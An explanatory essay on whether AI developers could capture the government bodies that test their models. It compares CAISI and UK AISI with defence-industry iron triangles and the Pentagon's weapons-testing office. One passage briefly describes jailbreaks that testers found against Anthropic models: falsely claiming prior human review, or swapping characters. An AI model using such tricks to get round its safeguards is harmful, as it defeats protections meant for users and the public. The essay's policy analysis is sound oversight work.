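# Could AI developers capture the government bodies that test their models? The iron triangle and its signs

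## What government AI testing bodies do and what an iron triangle is

Since 2023 several governments have set up organisations to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) for dangerous abilities. The two most prominent are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. Their researchers examine models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before release. Neither body issues licences or makes binding rules, and both need the developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model.

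An iron triangle is a lasting alliance of a government agency, the legislators who fund and oversee it, and an organised industry, each supplying what the others need. The term comes from the study of American politics, where it helps explain how policy in one field, such as weapons buying or water projects, can serve the same narrow group for decades under both parties. Whether such an alliance could form around the AI testing bodies depends heavily on what they need from developers and what they can offer in return.

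### How a test works

A frontier-model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, usually many times, and record how far it gets. They concentrate on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon.

UK AISI published a typical result on 1 December 2026. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. According to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it simulates the IT systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The model has to break in without human help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger defences than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2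 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the models had their cyber safeguards turned off. These safeguards are the training and filters that make a public model refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to attack a network gets the same score as one that can't, so a tester who wants to measure ability needs a version that won't refuse. If the model is closed, the tester normally has to get that version from the developer.

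Testers also want the model early, because findings that arrive after release can't affect the decision to release it. They want technical help too, because they need to know which tools the model works best with and how much computing time it needs on a hard task. If they get this wrong, the model underperforms in testing, and a dangerous model can look safe.

Models with published weights are one large exception to this dependence. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company publishes them, anyone with enough computers can run the model without asking. CAISI regularly evaluates Chinese models this way. NIST, its parent agency, lists 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from the company Z.ai. But open models trail the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks the leading ones matched closed models released four to seven months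 earlier, so a government that wants to know about the most capable models still has to ask the companies that own them.

### The American and British institutions

The United States and Britain announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The American body, first called the US AI Safety Institute, grew out of an executive order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), he presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation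 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. Its current agreements with developers date from when it was called CAISI.

CAISI's duties go well beyond testing. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, which NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* (December 2025) describes as including national security evaluations, research on the security of AI systems, comparisons of American and foreign AI, and voluntary standards. It also drafts guidance for other evaluators. In November 2026 it asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Lutnick has also designated this small office, which examines the companies' models, as industry's primary point of contact in the US government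 for testing and research on frontier AI.

The US office is very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that it had around a dozen staff in 2024. In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. It also lacks permanent legal standing, so whoever runs the executive branch decides its name, its tasks and perhaps whether it exists. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would write it into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure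 advanced by House Science* (2026).

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to a minister. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its early funding was about £100 million, which Araujo and colleagues list as meant to last until 2030. The Associated Press comparison implies that its budget is now roughly $80 million a year, so it has evidently outgrown that first allocation. Inspect, its free evaluation framework, has users at several other national institutes and among independent evaluators, some of them American.

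The two bodies differ in size, but neither has the legal power to compel a developer to hand over a model. NIST describes participation in CAISI's testing as voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation would change that. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI stood to lose access to new models from both companies, and that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The White House had asked the companies to hold the models back until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, during which the British government had no legal means of restoring it.

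The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, is a stronger body than CAISI or UK AISI. It has an AI safety unit and, like them, treats evaluating general-purpose models as a core activity. It also regulates the whole EU market for AI under the AI Act, which Araujo and colleagues point out is a far broader mandate. Working with UK AISI is voluntary, whereas a developer that turns down the AI Office has to deal with it as a regulator.

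### What developers have agreed to

The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways each company could make its models safer.

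In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the total to five developers. The older agreements had by then been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. SecureWorld described the five as every major US frontier lab, although Meta was not among them.

NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the most detailed public account of the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

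Developers also benefit from this testing. Experts attack their models and report the flaws privately, and developers can tell customers that the government has examined a model. SecureWorld reports that earlier work between Anthropic and the centre uncovered ways around the safety mechanisms on Anthropic's models. A user could claim that a human had already reviewed the request, or swap certain characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these flaws.

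NIST's announcements don't specify a minimum time between handing over a model and releasing it, whether a developer may see a draft report or stop its publication, or how either side can end the arrangement. These are the terms that matter most for judging the testers' independence. The only mention of consequences is a phrase about "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer who dislikes a finding can release the model anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and priority access to top models, but developers grant that access voluntarily, as events in September showed.

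### Capture, sub-governments and the triangle

Capture happens when an industry steers a public body away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The usual example is a regulator, which can write lenient rules for an industry or keep its competitors out. A testing body has less to offer an industry because it can neither approve nor ban a model. But it does decide which dangers to look for, how hard to look and what to publish, and a captured body would make those decisions to suit the industry.

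Political scientists have an older term, sub-government, for a small, closed group that decides policy in one field while presidents and the public mostly focus on other things. The iron triangle is the best-known form of sub-government. The journalist Theodore White used the phrase in his book on the 1972 presidential election, and Gordon Adams used it as the title of his 1981 study of defence contractors.

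An invented example shows the three exchanges. Suppose a federal bureau builds dams in dry farming country, and the members of Congress who oversee it represent the dry districts. They approve the bureau's budget, and the bureau builds dams in their districts, which they take credit for at election time. The growers who use the water give those members campaign money and votes, and the members write laws that keep the water cheap. The bureau supplies the growers with water, and their association sends lobbyists to defend the bureau when a president proposes to cut it. Taxpayers elsewhere cover the cost at a few dollars each, and hardly any of them attend hearings about irrigation.

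Nobody in this example need be corrupt or cynical, and the engineers may sincerely believe in building dams. The alliance lasts because each party would lose something by leaving and no outsider offers to replace what it would lose. The growers are the bureau's constituency, meaning the organised group outside government that will defend its budget, powers and independence. An agency whose only constituency is the industry it deals with always has a reason to keep that industry content.

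Some people defend such arrangements as ordinary democracy, in which the voters who care most about a policy elect representatives who deliver it. They are partly right, because an iron triangle can exist without capture, and the dams might be worth building. An industry can also capture an agency without any help from legislators.

In an American iron triangle for AI testing, CAISI would be the bureau. Developers already give it access and technical help, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support. Legislators provide its budget and could pass a statute for it. CAISI provides expert testing and the good name of a government partner. Developers and legislators would make the usual exchange of donations and jobs for favourable laws. Each corner therefore has a candidate, though that alone doesn't make an alliance. The model fits Britain less well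 because the testing body there is a directorate of a department, and ministers rather than parliamentary committees decide what it may spend.

Unlike bribery, which is the crime of buying a particular decision from an official, capture can be entirely lawful. It can happen through a lobbyist's support at budget time, the prospect of a well-paid job, or early access that a company might not renew. Nobody has to ask for a favour, and officials may not notice that their judgement has changed.

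Agreement with a developer also doesn't amount to capture. If a company reports that its model can't help an amateur build a weapon, and testers with full access find the same, both may be right. To distinguish capture from honest agreement, one would need to know whether the testers would have reached and published the opposite finding if the evidence had supported it and the developer had objected. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, which is a large part of why capture is hard to prove.

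Capture is probably easiest to confuse with weakness. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, CAISI might skip an important test because nobody on the staff has time to run it, and from outside the gap would look the same as one a developer had asked for. It counts as capture only if the industry caused it, for instance if a company threatened to withdraw access over the test or lobbied to keep the budget small. If a White House buries an awkward finding for its own reasons, the tester has lost its independence, but that is political control rather than capture because the developers didn't cause it.

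## Adams's 1981 study of defence contractors, and the weapons-testing office that followed

Political scientists described groups like the dam-builders and their growers long before anyone called them triangles. In 1939 Ernest Griffith wrote of "whirlpools" in Washington, in which the same few legislators, officials, lobbyists and scholars worked on a problem such as farm prices or shipping and dealt with one another more than with colleagues in their own institutions. J. Leiper Freeman's close study of the Bureau of Indian Affairs and its committees in Congress, published in 1955, showed how much a bureau chief and a few committee members could settle while the president attended to other things. The journalist Douglass Cater popularised the name "sub-government" in 1964. His best-known case was sugar. The law fixed how much each group of producers could sell in the American market, and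 a committee chairman, some Agriculture Department officials and the producers' lobbyists largely decided the shares.

Earlier writers worked from observation and case histories. Adams (1981), in *The Politics of Defense Contracting*, tried to document one sub-government company by company. He ran military research at the Council on Economic Priorities, a New York research group, and had already published a study of the B-1 bomber. The book covers eight leading contractors in the 1960s and 1970s: Boeing, General Dynamics, Grumman, Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Northrop, Rockwell International and United Technologies. It draws largely on public records, such as contract awards, campaign-finance filings and reports on officials who changed jobs.

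Adams describes an arrangement more ordinary and more durable than the plot hinted at in much of the Vietnam-era writing on the "military-industrial complex". The Pentagon, the defence committees of Congress and the companies each do what their position rewards, and they work hard to keep others out. In time they become "unwitting victims of their own isolation", convinced that what suits them also suits the country.

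### How each channel feeds the alliance

The iron triangle in defence is based on contracts. The government is the only large buyer of bombers and submarines, and it chooses among a handful of sellers. Once it has picked one, switching is slow and expensive, so the Pentagon and the company come to depend on each other about equally. Senator William Proxmire, a persistent critic of defence waste, called this "a military-contract treadmill" in 1970. Contracts also bring in legislators, because a weapons programme creates jobs in particular members' districts, and those members would be voting against a local factory if they opposed the weapon. Companies can add to this effect by spreading subcontracts across the districts of influential members, a practice that the journalist James Fallows described in 2002.

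Research money arrives years before production money, and Adams treats it as central to the triangle. By the book's count, defence and aerospace programmes at the Pentagon, NASA and the Energy Department received more than 60% of federal spending on research and development. Specialists in the agencies and the companies use this money to define new weapons and missions long before most of Congress hears of them. By the time a committee votes on production, the agency has years of work to protect, and the company that did the research knows the requirement better than any rival. Some of this closeness is inevitable, as Adams concedes, because somebody has to tell the Pentagon what engineers can build, and it doesn't always harm the public.

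Many of the same specialists meet on federal advisory committees, the panels of outsiders that agencies consult on technical and policy questions. A company gives up little more than an employee's time to hold a seat, and it learns early what the agency wants and can suggest changes. The agency gets expert advice almost free. Academics or critics of the weapon could hold these seats, but most of the people who know the hardware well work for contractors.

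Each company also keeps an office in Washington, whose staff follow bills, procurement decisions, research plans, coming regulations and the interests of key members of Congress. Adams observes that the Pentagon and Congress can come to learn about each other through these offices, which makes the offices hard to do without. Taxpayers covered some of the cost. *The Role of Lobbyists in the Defense Budget and Procurement Process* (Rock, 1986), an Army War College essay, describes a 1977 Pentagon audit of ten big contractors. Rockwell had claimed $17,185 for 100 prints of a film promoting its B-1 bomber, and Martin Marietta had claimed $181,000 for building rapport with members of Congress from states where it had offices. In October 1981 the Pentagon barred contractors from billing it for lobbying, though a Lockheed executive said he had no problem with the rule because he didn't expect it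 to cost his company much.

Campaign committees were a newer channel of influence when the book came out. A political action committee (PAC) collects donations, typically from a company's managers and employees, and passes them to candidates. Congress had lifted a bar on such committees for government contractors only in the 1970s. Through a PAC, a company can support the members of Congress who authorise and fund its weapons, and those members can see who supports them. Contractors still make large political donations. According to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* (2026), Lockheed Martin's employee PAC gave about $1.2 million to political committees in the first quarter of 2026, and the chair of the House Armed Services Committee received $68,000 from contractors through his campaign. The industry spends far more on lobbying.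 Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024) reports that it spent $139 million on 904 lobbyists in 2023.

The last channel is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it deals with. Adams traced it for both the Pentagon and NASA. In the mid-1980s, by Rock's figures, about 540 retired officers and senior civilians a year went from the Pentagon to contractors, while about 25 people went the other way. In one of the more blatant cases, General Dynamics hired a defence adviser to Senator Robert Morgan during a debate over its FB-111 bomber. The adviser kept advising the senator while on the company's payroll, and Morgan became a leading advocate of the plane. Ordinary moves matter more to the argument, because an officer of fifty who hopes to work in the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Once hired,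 he brings its managers his contacts and his sense of how Pentagon officials think. People on both sides end up sharing assumptions about which weapons the country needs.

Defence officials have continued to go to work for contractors. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, counted at least 380 senior defence officials and officers who became contractors' lobbyists, board members, executives or consultants. A quarter of the Defense Department officials POGO tracked in *Brass Parachutes* had gone to the five largest contractors.

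Together, these channels explain why Adams thinks outsiders rarely get a say in weapons decisions. Nobody has to suppress the case against a weapon, because hardly anyone is in a position to make it. A critic of a new bomber arrives after the agency and the company have spent years defining it. Much of what the critic needs to know is secret or belongs to the company. Most of the engineers who could check the company's claims work for a contractor, used to, or hope to. A member of Congress who wants a second opinion may well get it from a contractor's Washington office.

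### Disclosure as the remedy

If the alliance depends on information that outsiders lack, publishing that information should weaken it. Adams therefore recommends changing the disclosure rules to curb some of the companies' political power, and suggests ways to open the triangle to wider scrutiny by Congress and the public.

The main lobbying law dated from 1946, and Rock describes it as vague when Congress passed it and even weaker after the courts interpreted it. Lobbyists filed their reports with two officers of Congress who had no power to investigate them. Officials who moved to a contractor had to report the job, but a 1975 study found that about a third of them didn't. Several attempts to pass a stronger lobbying law failed in the late 1970s under pressure from groups ranging from one-man church lobbies to the US Chamber of Commerce.

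Still, these remedies seem weak compared with the problem Adams describes. If Adams is right that legislators gain from the alliance, most of them already know roughly who is paying whom, and a better register won't change what they want. Disclosure works when someone outside the alliance reads the filings and has the power to act on them. Even then, a senator couldn't learn from a complete list of a company's lobbyists and donations whether its gun can hit a helicopter.

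### What the records prove

The book's evidence establishes contact and money, but influence is harder to establish, partly because of the study's design. Adams picked the most powerful contractors and then showed that they had many contacts in government. Without a comparison group of less successful companies, the study can't show whether those contacts led to the contractors' success or resulted from it. Retired generals may help a company win contracts, or the company may hire them because it already has many contracts to manage.

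The wider literature had the same weakness. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973) reports that scholarly journals from 1956 to 1970 contained only a few attempts to check the theory's main propositions against evidence, although people were using it to explain everything from the federal budget to riots. In 1987 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, went further than counting how many people had changed jobs. Its report *DOD Revolving Door* examined mid-level and senior people who had left the Pentagon in fiscal 1983 and 1984, and tried to establish how often they went to work for a contractor on the same project they had handled in government. This tells us more about possible influence than a count of job changes does, but it still measures the opportunity for influence rather than its effect.

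The best test of the hiring channel came decades later. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions at 12,869 firms and looked for experience in any of 187 federal agencies. More than half of the firms had at least one person with such experience. The test depends on when firms win contracts, which should be before the job if officials earn jobs by steering contracts to a firm, and after it if the firm wants their knowledge of how government buys. Emery and Faccio's own summary in ProMarket, *New research shows the revolving door costs taxpayers billions* (2025), reports that firms were almost twice as likely to win procurement contracts after appointing a former official.

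This is evidence against widespread bribery, though illegal deals may be too rare to show up in so large a sample. It is much weaker evidence against Adams's theory, which doesn't depend on bribery. A company that wins more business by hiring people who know the system is close to what he described. After such appointments, the simpler contracts were also more likely to be renegotiated, which raised their cost, so the public may be paying for the practice.

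Rock gave the best contemporary reply to Adams. By the time a weapon's budget is big enough for Congress to examine, he argued, the weapon has already beaten its rivals inside the Pentagon. If Congress accepts that the weapon is needed, the company can influence little more than how many the government buys. Rock also thought lobbyists did useful work by explaining new technology and sometimes bringing competition into decisions that had none. He thought the strongest force was pork-barrel politics, in which legislators protect jobs at home whether or not a contractor asks them to. His point about timing helps Adams, who also thinks the real decisions are made early, in research, where Rock admits that contractors have influence. The point about jobs is more damaging to Adams, because if members would have voted for the weapon anyway, the campaign money bought very little.

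A single case, such as the B-1 bomber, is hard to interpret. Rockwell, which built the bomber, was one of the eight companies and lobbied hard for it, including with the film, but President Carter cancelled production in 1977. Research money kept the test aircraft flying, and President Reagan put the bomber back into production in 1981. Believers in the iron triangle can argue that research funding helped the programme survive a hostile president, just as the theory predicts, while sceptics can argue that the decision changed each time because voters had changed the president.

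The 1990s gave the theory a larger test, because the Soviet collapse removed the reason for much of the defence spending. A 1997 essay in The American Prospect blames the iron triangle for how little changed. Real defence spending still ran at about 85% of its Cold War average. The Clinton administration set aside roughly $2 billion to move defence firms into civilian work, while contractors secured billions more in support for arms exports and mergers. But the essay also describes conflicting interests within the defence sector. Electronics firms wanted money for new technology, the big manufacturers wanted to keep building existing planes and ships, and many officers cared more about their troops than about either.

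Later scholars have pressed that point. People within the Pentagon, Congress and the industry want different things, and the model leaves out universities, think tanks and the press. Hugh Heclo had already argued in 1978 that looser networks of experts were replacing closed triangles. The model also treats the triangle as rigid, so it doesn't explain how a war or an election might loosen it.

For the AI testing bodies, the book is most useful as a list of channels of influence to watch. It is a poor guide to how much influence passes through them, and the most basic channel, contract income, is largely missing in the AI case. The eight companies depended on Pentagon contracts, whereas no developer depends on CAISI or UK AISI for its income.

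### A tester inside the Pentagon

Two years after the book appeared, Congress created an office to check whether weapons work. This was a different way of trying to get better information out of the alliance.

Until then the armed services had largely run and judged the operational tests of weapons they were sponsoring. Operational testing puts a weapon in the hands of troops under realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that these tests are meant to find out whether the weapon will be useful in combat, and not only whether it meets its technical specifications. An army that has promised Congress a new gun wants it to pass, as do the company building it and the members of Congress whose districts make the parts.

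The result was a series of embarrassments. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The abbreviation DOT&E is used for both the post and the office.

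The office's original terms settled questions that the published AI testing agreements leave open. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section preserves those terms in its notes on later amendments. The president appoints the director from civilian life, without regard to party and with Senate confirmation. The president can also dismiss the director, but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Under the 1983 law, operational testing of a major weapon couldn't start until the director had approved the test plan, including its funding, in writing. Afterwards, the director had to report on whether the testing had been adequate and whether the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon couldn't decide to go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until the defence committees of Congress had received that report.

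The reporting line was the cleverest part of the office's design. The committees had to receive the director's report with "precisely the same content" as the version sent to the secretary of defence, who could attach comments but couldn't edit it. So the director could deliver bad news without the secretary's permission, and before large sums were committed.

Congress has adjusted the details ever since. In 1989 it took several of these provisions out of the section, but the law still requires a report before full production. In 1993 it dropped the rule that the director report to the secretary personally. A year later it let the director take views straight to the secretary without anyone's approval, and required an unclassified version of any classified annual report. In 2016 it gave the annual report an expiry date, which it postponed twice and then removed in 2021. In 2022 it required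 the public version to be free of distribution controls, after the Pentagon had begun to restrict unclassified material.

Like the AI testing bodies, DOT&E can't veto what it tests. The defence secretary can still buy a missile after DOT&E reports that it doesn't work. But because the government is the weapons maker's customer, the maker can't respond to an unwelcome test by withholding the weapon, as an AI developer can with a model.

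### The Sergeant York and the Bradley

The Sergeant York was a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis, built by Ford Aerospace to protect army columns from aircraft. Its early tests went badly, and the radar had trouble telling targets from the background. The Pentagon didn't fill the director's post until 1985. The first director, John Krings, had been a test pilot at McDonnell Douglas, one of the eight companies in Adams's study. That year the army ran new operational tests of the gun, which the new office observed. In August Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

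The cancellation counts against the strictest version of the triangle, since the army and the contractor both wanted the gun and lost. It also counts against the view that an industry background is disqualifying. But the office was not solely responsible for the cancellation. The gun had been failing in public for years, and a defence secretary who wanted to cancel it could cite the tests as his reason.

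The quarrel over the Bradley, an armoured infantry carrier, was about how to test it. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working elsewhere in the secretary's office, wanted the army to fire Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition, as they would be in battle. Burton said the army preferred to fill the fuel tanks with water and leave out the live ammunition, and then tried to transfer him to Alaska. The army replied that it would learn more by testing parts and materials first than by blowing up complete vehicles. That argument has some merit, but Burton was worried about fire, and a Bradley with water in its fuel tanks won't catch fire.

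Burton had no legal protection, but his allies in Congress and the press kept him in his job long enough to get more realistic tests. The army later improved the Bradley's protection. In 1986 Congress made live-fire testing a legal requirement for major combat systems, and in 1994 it added such testing to DOT&E's duties, so the work no longer depended on one colonel. The Bradley case also shows that the army could undermine a test without falsifying the results, by choosing what went into the fuel tanks.

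### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered most of the office's staff cut. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

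The size of the cut depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that 30 remained. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the budget fell by almost 80%. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth also kept only one post in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials, and gave the office seven days to end its contractor support.

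The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre working as a contractor, held the office's test data as well as supplying analysts. When Hegseth ended the institute's work, the remaining staff had trouble getting at the data for about two months. The senior posts also mattered, because deputy directors of that rank had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms and had kept the office running when directors and administrations changed.

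Congress ordered an audit, which GAO published in June 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* credits the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, but finds that it reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's action officers, the staff who follow individual weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws. This is the judgement of staff who had just lost most of their colleagues, and nobody has yet traced a failed weapon to the cuts. Some former officials had told Defense One in 2025 that the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety.

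The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 to 173 according to GAO, or from 251 to 152 according to POGO. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts alone may not explain the fall. The programmes removed included the army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren describes the aircraft as one of the army's highest priorities.

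The office's oversight already had a gap before the cuts. The Pentagon can buy weapons it wants to field quickly through a route called the middle tier of acquisition. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, and action officers feared that the services would use the fast route to avoid the testing that the law requires elsewhere. A sponsor can avoid a tester it dislikes without reducing the tester's powers, by using another purchasing route.

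On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Defense Department called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, but the reports were unclassified. In mid-August POGO found that the files were still on the site for anyone who knew the address, and it then published its own links to them. POGO also argues that the removal appears to break federal law. One statute requires an unclassified report, and another requires public access to reports that the Pentagon must send to Congress. Two members of Congress, Warren and Norcross, demanded an explanation from Hegseth (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

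Whether any of this is capture depends on who caused it. Contractors with weak weapons gain from a weaker tester, but the public record contains no evidence that they asked for one. In August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth whether the services or industry representatives had helped decide which programmes came off the list, and requested an answer by the 26th. Unless the answer is yes, the episode looks like political control rather than capture.

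### Which protections held

DOT&E still exists because only Congress can abolish it. The law still provides for a Senate-confirmed director, requires operational testing of major weapons, and makes full production wait for the director's report. Hegseth could cut only what the law left to the department's discretion, which the word "non-statutory" in his order describes fairly well. This covered the number of staff, their seniority, the data contract and the oversight of programmes that the statute doesn't name, so an office can lose most of its staff and still keep all its legal duties.

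Congress tried to close the gap with a law of 18 December 2025, which required the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to do the job. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, it also barred the secretary until 30 September 2027 from closing, transferring or weakening seven named testing programmes, including one that assesses cyber defences and one that works on aircraft survivability. The secretary can waive the ban case by case, after sending the committees a plan and waiting 30 days. Congress also ordered the director to assess the command network for missile defence of the American homeland, so that at least this programme can't be dropped from the list unnoticed.

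These provisions have had mixed results so far. Warren and Norcross read the GAO audit as proof that the Pentagon isn't meeting the funding requirement. They also complained that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress the legally required analysis of the cuts. The annual reports did not stay on the website, despite the legal duty to publish them. Even so, DOT&E's statute gave Congress a standard to hold Hegseth to and gave auditors duties against which to measure the damage. CAISI has no statute, so it would have neither safeguard if a commerce secretary made similar cuts.

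People outside the Pentagon who took an interest in the office protected it best. Members of the armed services committees wrote letters and passed amendments, GAO sent auditors, and POGO saved the reports, but none of them has yet restored the staff. The version of the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 on Bill Sponsor has a section on the office's deputy directors, the rank that Hegseth eliminated.

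## The case that developers will capture the bodies that test their models

Unlike DOT&E, CAISI and UK AISI have no statutory basis. Weapons makers can't withhold their weapons from DOT&E, but AI developers can refuse to hand over a model. Several critics think this gives developers too much influence over the testing.

Hatheway (2026) made the argument in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, two days after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. She grants that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous, but says "they are not independent of industry influence". She points to CAISI's voluntary agreements, its role as industry's point of contact, and the companies' share of the field's people and machines. By her figures, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.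 Her complaint is that most of the people who could check the companies' systems work for the companies. She doesn't accuse any company of changing a finding.

UK AISI has more staff and money, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds a similar weakness there. He rated the institute against six requirements for legitimate authority and gave it the lowest mark, "failing", for its power to correct or stop what it oversees. He adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. He rated the institute's accountability as adequate, largely because it publishes reports on its evaluations. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements, and the low mark reflects missing powers rather than any sign that results have been distorted.

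The complaint is older than CAISI's current agreements. In May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, cited reports in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it wanted to their latest models. Many evaluators told the institute that existing tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Access has improved since then, and the Washington think tank CEPA reports that UK AISI has now evaluated more than 30 frontier models. But developers still decide whether to grant access.

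### What would pass along each side

These critics write mostly about testers and developers, but an iron triangle also needs legislators who gain from the arrangement. The table compares the exchanges Adams described in defence with their likely counterparts in AI testing.

| Exchange | Defence | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Industry to agency | Weapons, technical knowledge, lobbying for the programme | Access to unreleased models, technical help, support for the tester's budget |
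| Agency to industry | Contracts and research money | Private reports of flaws, and a government test that reassures customers and legislators |
| Legislators to agency | Budgets | Budgets and perhaps a statute |
| Agency to legislators | Jobs in their districts | Expert advice, and credit for acting on AI risk |
| Industry to legislators | Donations and local jobs | Donations and local investment |
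| Legislators to industry | Votes for its weapons | Favourable AI laws, or none |

The AI version might begin with a developer lending CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The testers find a dozen flaws and report them privately, the developer fixes them, and its salespeople tell banks and hospitals that the government has examined the model. A senator under pressure to do something about AI points to the testing programme and votes for its budget, which the developer's lobbyists also support. Everyone has done something useful so far, but a report concluding that the next model is too dangerous to sell would embarrass all of them. The senator would have to explain why the law lets the company sell it anyway, the developer would lose customers, and the testers might lose access to the developer's models.

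The comparison with defence fails on money, because a testing body awards no contracts for the models it tests. A defence secretary can ruin a company by cancelling its bomber, but CAISI has no order to cancel. No factories depend on CAISI either, so a member of Congress who votes to cut its budget puts hardly anyone in their district out of work. Developers build data centres that bring local jobs, but they would do so whether or not CAISI existed.

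Another difference is that government paid for much of the early work on new weapons, whereas AI developers pay for their own research. Developers therefore know their models long before anyone in government does, and officials can't use research funding to demand an earlier look.

Without contracts, a full triangle is less likely because legislators have little to lose if the testing stops, but the tester is just as vulnerable to capture. An iron triangle lasts only if all three parties would lose by leaving it, whereas a developer can capture a tester as long as the tester has more to lose by leaving. The Pentagon and its contractors depend on each other about equally, but CAISI needs a developer's models far more than the developer needs CAISI. That would change somewhat if government departments required a CAISI test before buying a model, because a good result would then help the developer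 make sales, and Congress would have contracts to argue over.

The AI version is also young, so at most it could be an iron triangle that is still forming. Adams described relationships that had survived several presidents and a change of party, while the American testing body is only three years old.

### A few companies and many citizens

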